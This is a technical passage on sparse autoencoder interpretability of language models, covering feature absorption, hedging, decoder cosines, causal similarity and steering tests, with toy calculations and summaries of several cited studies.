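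Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each noun category from some of its words, then projected the held-out words and random words onto it. As predicted, the held-out words landed near 1 and the random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the output vectors among the words. This is good evidence that the categories have their own directions.

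The evidence for perpendicular offsets is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports the same geometry for opposites such as joy and sadness, for categories made of random objects, and for random, untrained output vectors. Two random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so nearly perpendicular pairs are very common. Averaging can also produce right angles. If p, q and r are perpendicular token vectors of length one, and their average is used as the vector for a made-up category, then the difference between p and the average is exactly perpendicular to the average, whatever the tokens mean. Right angles are therefore compatible with hierarchy but can't be used to detect it.

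Hierarchical geometry can also arise from association. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other in text more often. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more than with "organism". They measure this with the score

M = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

where r is the number of joint occurrences divided by the number expected by chance. On average, M falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Their fitted curve implies that a word and its immediate parent occur together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts (M = 0.57), and words two steps apart about 1.2 times as often.

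They prove that, if the score depends only on distance and decreases as distance grows, word vectors built from these scores separate broad categories first and finer ones later. In their example, one direction separates animals from plants, and the next directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They observe this order in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from nearby words, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. The model therefore doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchy to produce this geometry.

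These vectors depend on how often words appear together, not on why. In Nava and Wyart's idealised account, M is the dot product of two word vectors. Words that appear together four times as often as expected by chance, like coffee and morning in the invented sample, have an M of 1.2, about twice the value for a word and its parent. A large dot product could therefore reflect either a sub-concept or an association.

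### Why an espresso latent may or may not point towards coffee

Neither study examines the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders. Park and colleagues work only with the model's last step, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method requires concepts with single-token names, which rules out Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player. But we can divide any direction into a part along the coffee latent's direction and a part perpendicular to it. The cosine between a coffee latent and an espresso latent depends on which latent writes the coffee part when the text mentions espresso.

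If the coffee latent fires on espresso, it writes the general part. The espresso latent then only adds the offset, so its decoder cosine with the coffee latent is near 0. If the coffee latent doesn't fire on espresso, as happens in absorption, the espresso latent writes both parts and their cosine is high. The table compares these cases with the morning latent, assuming the general part and the offset have equal length.

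| Latent compared with the coffee latent | How often the coffee latent fires when this latent fires | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso latent that adds only the offset | 1 | 0 |
| Espresso latent that also carries the general part | 0 | 0.71 |
| Morning latent | 0.08 | 0 |

The same sub-concept can thus show complete inclusion without a similar direction, or a similar direction without inclusion. Intermediate cases are possible if the coffee latent fires on only some mentions of espresso or fires more weakly on them. A search that required both signs would miss both espresso latents in the table. Cosine alone would not separate the first espresso latent from the morning latent, although their firing patterns clearly differ.

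Latents for sibling concepts can be misleading in the opposite way. Suppose the decoder directions of an espresso latent and a cappuccino latent both contain the general coffee component. If their offsets from it are perpendicular to each other and as long as that component, their decoder cosine is 0.5, even though neither concept includes the other and the latents need not fire together.

The second espresso latent in the table is the hardest to classify. Its high cosine and lack of joint firing look the same as those of two synonymous latents that fire on different mentions of coffee. Near misses from within the general concept, such as sentences about filter coffee and instant coffee, can separate these possibilities, because an espresso latent should not fire on them. If it fires on some of them as strongly as on espresso, and the mentions it fires on don't differ consistently in meaning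 from those the other latent fires on, it is better described as a second coffee latent.

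## Can training make associated features look like synonyms?

How often two features occur together can affect their decoder cosine, even though the cosine is computed from the trained weights alone, because those weights are fitted to a particular set of texts. When two features often occur together, training can minimize its loss by including part of one feature's direction in the decoder direction of the other's latent.

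### How absorption works

Let d_gen and d_sp be perpendicular unit vectors, where d_gen represents coffee and d_sp distinguishes espresso from other coffee. A mention of filter coffee has the activation vector d_gen, and a mention of espresso has d_gen + d_sp. If the autoencoder has one latent per direction, espresso activates both latents, each with activation 1, for a total of 2.

Training can lower this total by changing both latents. It can tilt the espresso latent's decoder direction towards coffee, giving

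(d_sp + c d_gen) / √(1 + c²)

and it can subtract c d_sp from the coffee latent's encoder row. The coffee latent then fires with strength 1 on filter coffee but only 1 − c on espresso. If the espresso latent fires with strength √(1 + c²), the two contributions still add up to exactly d_gen + d_sp. The total activation is 1 − c + √(1 + c²), which falls from 2 at c = 0 to 1.41 at c = 1. At c = 1 the coffee latent is silent on espresso, so L0 falls too.

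*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proved for a construction of this kind that the L1 penalty always falls as c rises to 1, provided the specific feature sometimes occurs. The cosine between the two decoder directions is c / √(1 + c²). At c = 1 this gives the espresso latent described earlier, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the coffee latent and is easily mistaken for its synonym.

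Absorption adds no reconstruction error in this example because every espresso is a coffee. But a barista latent that had absorbed some of the coffee direction would also add it to the reconstruction when the barista was pouring tea. The table shows the value of c that minimizes the loss for different degrees of association, assuming equal strengths and, as before, a loss of squared error plus 0.1 per unit of activation.

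| Share of the other concept's mentions that involve coffee | Best c | Decoder cosine with coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (espresso) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 95% (barista) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8% (morning) | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Absorption should therefore give associated concepts similar directions only when the association is close to inclusion.

Chanin and colleagues saw both cases in small experiments with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the dictionary recovered all of them. When a specific feature fired only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent did not fire wherever the specific feature was present. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent still fired alongside it, but with strength 0.67 instead of 1. The reported activations imply a cosine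 of about 0.31 between the two decoder directions.

Partial absorption also appeared under strict inclusion when the strength of the general feature varied. The specific latent writes both features' directions in a fixed ratio, so the general latent has to supply whatever remains of the general direction. The general latent fired with strength 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and stopped firing when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Two latents can therefore fire together on some espresso mentions and not on others for reasons unrelated to meaning.

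### "Starts with S" and "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, a task where we know exactly which words have the general feature. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation vector, and looked for the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, with an L0 of 59, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

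The model also used this contribution. Chanin and colleagues zeroed each active latent and measured how far the score for the letter S fell relative to the average score for the other letters. On "short", zeroing the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe direction from that latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

A cosine of 0.12 is far below the 0.71 in the espresso example, presumably because the latent for "short" writes much more than the word's first letter. Other absorbing latents typically had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. These values are higher than chance but too low for anyone to mistake the latents for synonyms. The greater danger is that a researcher who misses the relation will remove only the main S latent to erase "starts with S", which would leave the feature intact on "short".

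Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of detected absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as an absorption only if none of the main latents for its letter activate, and a single other latent has both a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The cosine threshold is lenient, since roughly one random direction in nine would pass it, so detection depends mostly on the measured effect.

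Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. The metric probably underestimates absorption, because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general direction. It also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already copied the letter to a later token and removing latents on the word itself has little effect.

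### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies what happens when one of two correlated features has no latent.

Suppose the coffee latent fires with strength 1 exactly when coffee is present, and the dictionary has no latent for morning. The coffee latent's activation contains no information about which of the coffee texts mention the morning, so the squared error is lowest if the reconstruction always includes the average amount of morning. The bias vector supplies the average for texts without coffee, and the coffee latent supplies the difference. Before scaling to length one, its decoder direction becomes

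d_coffee + [P(morning given coffee) − P(morning given no coffee)] d_morning

In the earlier invented sample of sentences, the bracketed term is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. This mixing, called hedging, adds part of a positively correlated feature and subtracts part of a negatively correlated one.

Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The table compares their results with the formula.

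| Relation between the features | P(second given first) | P(second given no first) | Predicted share of second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing in the latent; the bias contains 0.2 of the second feature |
| Second occurs only with first | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | The latent has about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | The latent adds some of the second feature under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one |
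| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | The latent subtracts some of the second feature, even under a strong penalty |

With a second latent, the dictionary learned the correct features in both correlated cases. Under strict inclusion, a second latent would lead to absorption instead.

The encoder helps to tell hedging from absorption. Hedging tilts a latent's encoder row and decoder direction in the same way. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder row but does not change that latent's decoder direction.

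Hedging can also make two associated latents resemble each other. Suppose a coffee latent and a breakfast latent are both correlated with morning, which has no latent, and each decoder direction includes a morning component 0.15 times as long as the component for its own concept. This alone gives them a decoder cosine of only 0.02. But associated concepts tend to be correlated with many of the same features. If twenty perpendicular features like morning were missing from the dictionary, each contributing a component of the same length, the cosine would be 0.31, even if the underlying directions for coffee and breakfast were perpendicular.

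In a real model we don't know which features are missing, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents. They trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. A copy without the new latents received the same extra training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should change along the directions of the new latents, because the new latents now represent some of the missing features. The measure subtracts the change along random directions.

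In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It decreased with width but was still present at 65,536 latents. Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

### Mixing when L0 is too low

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still hedge if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Some of the features in an input then have no active latent, and the active latents can reduce the reconstruction error by including parts of features that tend to occur with the ones they represent.

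Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this with five features, with an average of two present at a time. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on negative components instead.

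The consequences could be widespread, because most pairs of topics in ordinary text exclude each other to some extent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that also subtracts a small amount of the Harry Potter feature.

They also trained dictionaries on 50 randomly correlated features, with 11 present on average. The dictionary trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were correct, while with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. The L0 of 5 dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the true directions, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean choosing the wrong one.

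A strong sparsity penalty can also favour dropping sub-concepts altogether. *HiPACE* (2026) considers k sub-concepts that are present at once, each with a specific part of length α and a shared general direction. Representing only the general direction gives a lower loss once the sparsity penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For three sub-concepts with specific parts of length 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the general direction replaces the specific ones.

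To find a suitable L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training dictionaries at several values and comparing their decoder directions with the activation vectors:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from each activation vector in a batch of b inputs.
2. Take the dot product of each result with every decoder direction.
3. Sort all these values from largest to smallest and read off the one at position n × b, with n around half the dictionary's width.

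Most features are absent from any one input, so a clean latent should usually have a dot product near zero. A latent that mixes many features will have larger dot products. In the experiments with 50 features, the score and the average absolute cosine between decoder directions were both lowest at the true L0 of 11, so an unsuitable L0 can itself raise decoder cosines.

For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the score rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, small sets of latents also predicted labelled concepts best near that L0. Most public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that mixing is common.

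The score is better at detecting a low L0 than at identifying the best one. In one layer of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, and an L0 of 750 seemed to be too high for some latents and too low for others. Raising L0 during training does not reliably fix the problem. In the toy model, dictionaries that started with too low an L0 kept many incorrect latents after it reached the right value, whereas those that started too high recovered.

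### Varying the correlation between known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much correlation between known concepts a dictionary can tolerate. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They varied the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, by repeating some sentences more often. They then trained several kinds of dictionary on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B without changing the models, so the experiment concerns correlations in the dictionary's training data, not in the language model's.

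The recovery score is the average, across concepts, of the correlation between each concept and the latent whose activation correlates best with it on test sentences. A perfect dictionary would score 1 regardless of how the training concepts were correlated. Supervised probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin. Their scores and those of SpADE, a design that makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts, were stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. Dictionaries trained on the differences between pairs of sentences had stable scores even at complete correlation.

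Most latents were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten latents. A low score for the best single latent can therefore result from a concept being split across latents or from a latent mixing several concepts.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by setting the best latent for each concept to five times its maximum activation. They measured the change in each concept with probes on the model's last layer. They calculated selectivity here by dividing the change in the intended concept by the summed changes in all values of the other concepts, so this score differs from selectivity in firing. The table gives the averages for weak and strong correlation in the training data.

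| Dictionary | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The sum covers seven to nine other values, so a score of 0.29 means an unrelated value changed very roughly 40–50% as much as the intended one. This happened even at a correlation of 0.1, and stronger correlation did not consistently make it worse, so mixing caused by correlated training data can't be the main explanation. The latents also didn't interfere with each other. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the sum of the latents' separate effects predicted the result almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98).

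The results suggest that a latent can cleanly detect one concept and still change several others. But the test covered only four concepts in artificial sentences, while a dictionary for ordinary text has to deal with thousands of correlations at once.

### Changing the training objective

Matryoshka dictionaries address absorption by ordering the latents. Training adds up the losses of several reconstructions. The first uses only the first few latents, later ones use more, and the last uses all of them. Suppose the smallest group has a latent for coffee but not one for espresso. On espresso, the group's squared error is 2 if the coffee latent is inactive, because the group misses both directions, and 1 if it fires. This loss therefore penalizes turning the coffee latent off. In a toy model with known general and specific features, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*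 (2025) reports absorption in a standard dictionary but not in a Matryoshka one.

However, the smallest group is a narrow dictionary, so its latents hedge. The coffee latent will take on some of the espresso direction because no other latent in the group can supply it. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting the weights of the losses balances absorption and hedging better but eliminates neither. Nesting also leaves a softer form of absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* found that when a general and a specific latent fire together, the general one tends to activate more weakly as the specific one activates more strongly.

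Sources disagree about whether nesting worsens reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes the reconstruction of nested dictionaries as competitive on a standard benchmark, with much less absorption and splitting than other designs. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists poorer reconstruction as a disadvantage of nesting. Martin-Linares and Ling also find that nested dictionaries still contain redundant latents. They repeatedly retrained one while keeping the encoder rows that mattered most for the model's predictions, which left a core of 197 latents. Dictionaries built around this core improved on several benchmark measures.

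An orthogonality penalty acts on the decoder directions instead. The version in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared dot product of every pair of directions to the loss:

λ Σ (d_j · d_k)²

For a fully absorbed espresso latent with a cosine of 0.71, the pair contributes 0.5λ to the penalty. For a latent like "short", with a cosine of about 0.1, it contributes about 0.01λ. Jin and colleagues object that penalties of this kind address absorption only indirectly, because absorption is defined by when latents fire. Such penalties could also remove real similarity. If a model places December and Christmas close together, perpendicular latents will misrepresent the model. A low decoder cosine is also weaker evidence that two latents differ in meaning if training has penalised high cosines.

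Jin and colleagues' own method, cross-sample consistency regularisation (C²R), uses activations as well as directions. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction. It then penalises the pair by

√(Σ h_j²) + √(Σ h_k²)

where the sums run over a batch of inputs, and weights this by the square of their cosine. Consider a batch with nine mentions of filter coffee and one of espresso. Separate coffee and espresso latents give √10 + 1 = 4.16, while full absorption gives 3 + 1.41 = 4.41. The L1 penalty has the opposite preference, with totals of 11 and 10.41. C²R also discourages dividing a concept between two synonymous latents. If a recipe latent and a café review latent have 64% and 36% of a coffee latent's energy, their terms add up to 1.4 times that of the single latent.

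The unweighted penalty does not favour complete separation, though. In the espresso example, it reaches its minimum of 4.12 when the espresso latent absorbs a quarter of the coffee direction, and further absorption raises it. This turning point depends on the ratio of the general feature's energy when it occurs alone to the energy of the specific part. In a test on 4,555 absorption pairs, the median ratio was 81.56, which puts the turning point at about a tenth of the general direction. Absorption was past the turning point in 88.1% of the pairs.

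Jin and colleagues report that C²R reduces both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Its weighting suggests it should work best on pairs whose directions are already similar. A pair with a cosine of 0.71 gets about 35 times the weight of a pair with a cosine of 0.12, so cases like "short" may be the hardest to correct.

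## Do features that fire together have the same effect on the model?

Firing patterns and decoder directions describe how a latent helps to reconstruct the activation vector. To find out how that contribution affects the rest of the model, we have to change the vector and measure how the output changes. Ablation removes the latent's contribution by replacing a(x) with a(x) − h_j(x) d_j, so it only has an effect on inputs where the latent fires. Steering adds a chosen amount s of the latent's direction, giving a(x) + s d_j, and can be applied to any input.

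Causal similarity uses ablation. If e_j(x) is the change in the next-token scores when we remove latent j, then

causal similarity = E[e_j · e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖² E‖e_k‖²)

This is 1 if removing either latent always changes the scores in the same way, up to a constant factor, and −1 if the changes are always opposite.

### A product of two similarities

Suvorikova and colleagues derive a simple relation between causal similarity and the other two measures. Suppose the contributions are small enough for us to treat F, the part of the model that turns a(x) into these scores, as linear near a(x). A small step along d_j then changes the output in proportion to J d_j, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation vector. Removing latent j changes the output by −h_j J d_j. If J is the same on every input, only the activations vary, so

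E[e_j · e_k] = E[h_j h_k] (J d_j · J d_k)

E‖e_j‖² = E[h_j²] ‖J d_j‖²

Substituting these into the definition gives

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

The last factor is the cosine between the two directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. If a coffee latent and a morning latent have an activation similarity of 0.9 but this downstream cosine is 0.1, their causal similarity is 0.09.

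Under these assumptions, causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, because a cosine never exceeds 1. It can be lower, though, so features that fire together don't necessarily have similar effects on the model. The table shows four ways the measures can combine.

| Pair of latents | Activation similarity | Decoder cosine | Downstream cosine | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated, with mostly different effects | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
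| Perpendicular directions, same effect | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nearly parallel directions, opposite effects | 0.9 | 0.98 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Synonyms that divide the inputs between them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablation alone can miss synonyms, as the last row shows. Removing a latent that isn't firing changes nothing, so two latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of exactly 0, even without the linear approximation. For example, a coffee latent that fires only in recipes and another that fires only in café reviews would score 0 no matter how similar their effects were. Low causal similarity is therefore evidence of different effects only when activation similarity is high.

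The second row arises if the later layers respond only to the sum of the two latents' components. Suvorikova and colleagues construct this case with J = v(d_j + d_k)ᵀ/2, which maps both d_j and d_k to v/2. For example, the scores might depend only on how strongly a text suggests breakfast, with coffee and morning contributing equally. The two latents would still not be synonyms, because they represent different things and might have different effects on another output.

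For the third row, let u and v be perpendicular directions of length one, and let

d_j = (u + εv) / √(1 + ε²) and d_k = (u − εv) / √(1 + ε²)

Suppose two latents have decoder directions u + εv and u − εv, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε²), which is 0.98 when ε = 0.1. If the model's output doesn't depend on u, only the v components affect it, and these point in opposite directions. For example, u might represent coffee and v whether the writer likes it. Removing one latent would then make "delicious" less likely, while removing the other would make it more likely.

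Such reversals should be rare at a decoder cosine of 0.98, because the output would have to be more than ten times as sensitive to v as to u, assuming that J keeps the two perpendicular. The effects would also be small, about a tenth of what a latent pointing along v would have, but cosine doesn't measure their size. At a decoder cosine of 0.5, the output needs to be only 1.7 times as sensitive to v, so a moderate cosine is much weaker evidence of shared effects than a very high one.

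### When the approximation fails

In a real language model, J depends on the input, because the later layers process each text differently. The ceiling on causal similarity therefore depends on how often the latents fire together, weighted by how sensitive the output is to them on each input. Suppose two latents each fire with strength 1 on 100 tokens and share 10 of them, so their activation similarity is 0.1. If the output is ten times as sensitive to both latents on the shared tokens as elsewhere, the ceiling rises to 0.92. So two latents that seldom fire together can still have similar effects overall if the output is much more sensitive to them on the few tokens they share.

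The linear approximation also gets worse as activations grow. Suvorikova and colleagues bound its error by a term that depends on the squared activations and on how sharply F curves along the whole path from a(x) to the ablated vector. The curvature at a(x) alone is not enough to bound the error. Their example, F(z) = z + Kz³, has zero curvature at z = 0. According to the derivative there, removing a contribution of 1 should change the output by −1, but the actual change is −1 − K.

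If J were constant, removing a given latent would always change the scores in the same direction, and only the size of the change would vary. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents with different designs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed each selected latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and compared the directions of the resulting changes. They measured each change against the dictionary's full reconstruction, so reconstruction error could not account for it.

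One group of latents came from a task where the model must recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 that had measurable effects in at least eight contexts, only 25 had effects with one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the dictionary, showed some other low-dimensional structure. Of the 239 latents active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the text, only 3 had a consistent direction. This makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise the scores of different words.

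These counts depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose for reporting, and many latents fit none of their categories. Still, a constant J would put every latent in the consistent group. The product formula is therefore more useful for understanding how similarity in firing can differ from similarity in effect than for predicting causal similarity in a language model.

Variation between contexts also matters when comparing two latents. If both write the same direction, small steps of equal size have the same effect on any given token, even if J varies between texts. But if we average the recipe latent's effects over recipes and the café latent's over reviews, the averages may differ only because the texts differ. Steering with both directions on the same texts is safer.

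### Does a matching direction predict an effect?

In a language model we rarely know the true direction of a feature, so we can't easily check whether a latent that points along it also has the right effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports an audit in a toy model where the directions are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and reconstructs them. It represents 22 of them well and drops the 10 least important. The audit compares two TopK dictionaries trained on the compressed vectors, each with 128 latents. One is good (k = 4) and the other is weaker (k = 13).

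For each of the 22 features, the audit finds the latent whose decoder direction has the largest cosine with it, ignoring the sign. It then presents the feature alone, removes the matched latent, and computes

ablation specificity = fall in the feature's output / average absolute change in the other outputs

The median was 168.8 in the good dictionary and 0 in the weaker one. Across both dictionaries, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657, so cosine accounted for about 43% of the variance.

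In the weaker dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents were inert, meaning they never fired in 500 presentations of their feature. Most of the inert latents were probably poor matches by direction too, which makes this result less surprising. Only about 11% of features in dictionaries trained with this setting had a match that passed the usual test, a cosine of at least 0.90. The abstract describes the inert cases as having passed this test, but the audit names only one that did, with a cosine of 0.92.

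A later run with exactly repeatable training gives a fairer estimate. In the weaker dictionary, 18 features had a matching latent with a cosine above 0.90, and 3 of those latents were inert. In the good dictionary, all 22 features had such a match, and 2 of the latents were inert, both with cosines above 0.999. Among latents that fired, the correlation between cosine and log specificity was 0.859 in the good dictionary and 0.471 in the weaker one. Direction was therefore a better guide to effect in the good dictionary, where there was less need to check the matches.

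The two matches in the good dictionary were inert because the toy model had placed some features in opposite directions, and the dictionary had one latent for each such pair. For example, latent 78 was the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8. It always fired for feature 1, with an ablation specificity of 535, but never for feature 8, because its activation can't be negative. Requiring a positive cosine would have ruled out the match with feature 8.

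Removing latent 78 had no effect on feature 8, but steering against the latent's direction raised feature 8 with a specificity of 310. A latent can therefore be useless for detecting a feature even though steering with its direction changes that feature effectively. For the same reason, two latents that have the same effect when steered may have different effects when ablated, so one test should not replace the other.

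The audit presents one feature at a time, so it can't show what happens when two latents fire together. A small check on a published GPT-2 Small dictionary doesn't show this either. Of 83 concepts, only 7 matched a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those latents was inert.

### Similar directions that activation rankings miss

Researchers often combine many latents to steer a model towards a behaviour, such as less toxic writing. They run the model on texts with and without the behaviour, score each latent by how much its activity differs, and keep those with the highest scores. If several latents write similar directions but fire on different inputs, this ranking may keep one and discard the rest.

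Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, try to recover the discarded latents. Their method takes the highest-ranked latents as a core, then adds each core latent's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine from a larger pool of fairly high-ranked latents. It keeps the total number of latents fixed and reduces each neighbour's weight in proportion to its cosine with the closest core latent.

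They tested this with four ranking methods on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The tasks were reducing toxicity, changing sentiment, and controlling whether the model relies on the prompt or its stored knowledge when the two conflict. The average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, and 17 of the gains were significant at the lenient level of p < 0.1. The largest gain was on toxicity in Llama, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. With the same ranking method, the gain on toxicity in Gemma was just 0.02 points.

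Liu and colleagues tested whether replacing low-ranked latents with random latents from the pool worked as well as replacing them with neighbours. Toxicity reduction in Gemma was 2 to 6 points worse with the random latents, which supports the idea that direction carries information that the activation ranking misses. However, the original methods' success rates in this comparison differ from those in the main results by up to 6 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

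The neighbours vary in how closely their labels match those of their core latents. A latent labelled as expressing strong frustration or anger had a neighbour for profanity and strong negative emotions, with a decoder cosine of only 0.20. A latent for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks, with a cosine of 0.44. If the labels are right, the neighbour with the higher cosine was the less related one. The experiment also measures only the combined effect of many latents, so it can't show that any one neighbour has the same effect as its core latent. A neighbour is a reasonable candidate for a synonym that activation scores would have hidden, but each candidate needs its own test.

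### Labels that describe a situation

Steering is also a common way to check a latent's label. If steering with a latent labelled "coffee" makes a model write about coffee, the label seems right. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that one such test is not enough, because the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. They instead run a grid of tests that vary the steering strength and compare single latents with groups of latents and with random directions.

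One of their examples is a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" and steered the model while asking it questions such as "Are you sentient?" The table shows how often the answers contained a disclaimer, with 96 answers at each steering strength.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
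|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Only the fall at negative strengths fits the label. At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with talk of deep contemplation and introspection. The label seems to describe when the latent normally fires, not how its direction affects the output.

But much of the text at +500 was damaged. Its vocabulary was less than half as varied as usual, and only 12 of the 96 answers had no repeated phrases and a reasonably varied vocabulary. A latent with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner evidence. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed almost as varied as before. From the label, we would expect fewer disclaimers here, but not the new voice.

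We don't know how common such latents are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in Qwen with a rule fixed in advance. It flagged only one, which they rejected on inspection, and it missed the disclaimer latent itself. They attribute this partly to Qwen, whose text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style. Two latents with the same label are best compared at several strengths, because they might both suppress disclaimers at one strength and produce quite different voices at another.

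### When one latent hides another

Removing one of two latents that fire together can have little effect when the other is enough. Suppose two coffee latents each contribute one unit of the coffee direction, and the score for "cup" rises with the coffee content up to one unit and then stays flat. Removing either latent alone leaves one unit, so the score doesn't change. Removing both lowers it to its minimum. If each latent were ablated only separately, both would look unimportant, and their causal similarity would be undefined because both effects are zero.

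We can detect this by removing both latents at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = e_jk(x) − e_j(x) − e_k(x)

Here e_jk(x) is the change from removing both latents. The interaction is zero if F is linear, and large if one latent was masking the other. The pairs of latents that Mueller and colleagues steered showed almost no interaction, although they represented different concepts, so masking isn't inevitable.

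Hoang and colleagues removed whole groups of latents that fire together. In one task, each prompt links sets of trigger words to labels, and the model has to produce the right label. They found nine latents in the TopK dictionary that were each active on at least 90% of the prompts, so any two fired together on at least 80%. Removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The group matters for the task, but removing the latents together can't show how much each one matters alone or whether any two have the same effect.

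Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a result that looks more like masking. They steered Qwen against three latents, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder, whose pairwise decoder cosines were between −0.02 and 0.24. At a strength of −500, steering against any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Steering against all three produced 7 texts out of 72 that had the layout of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of the content. Five other sets of three latents with a similar combined length produced no such texts out of 360.

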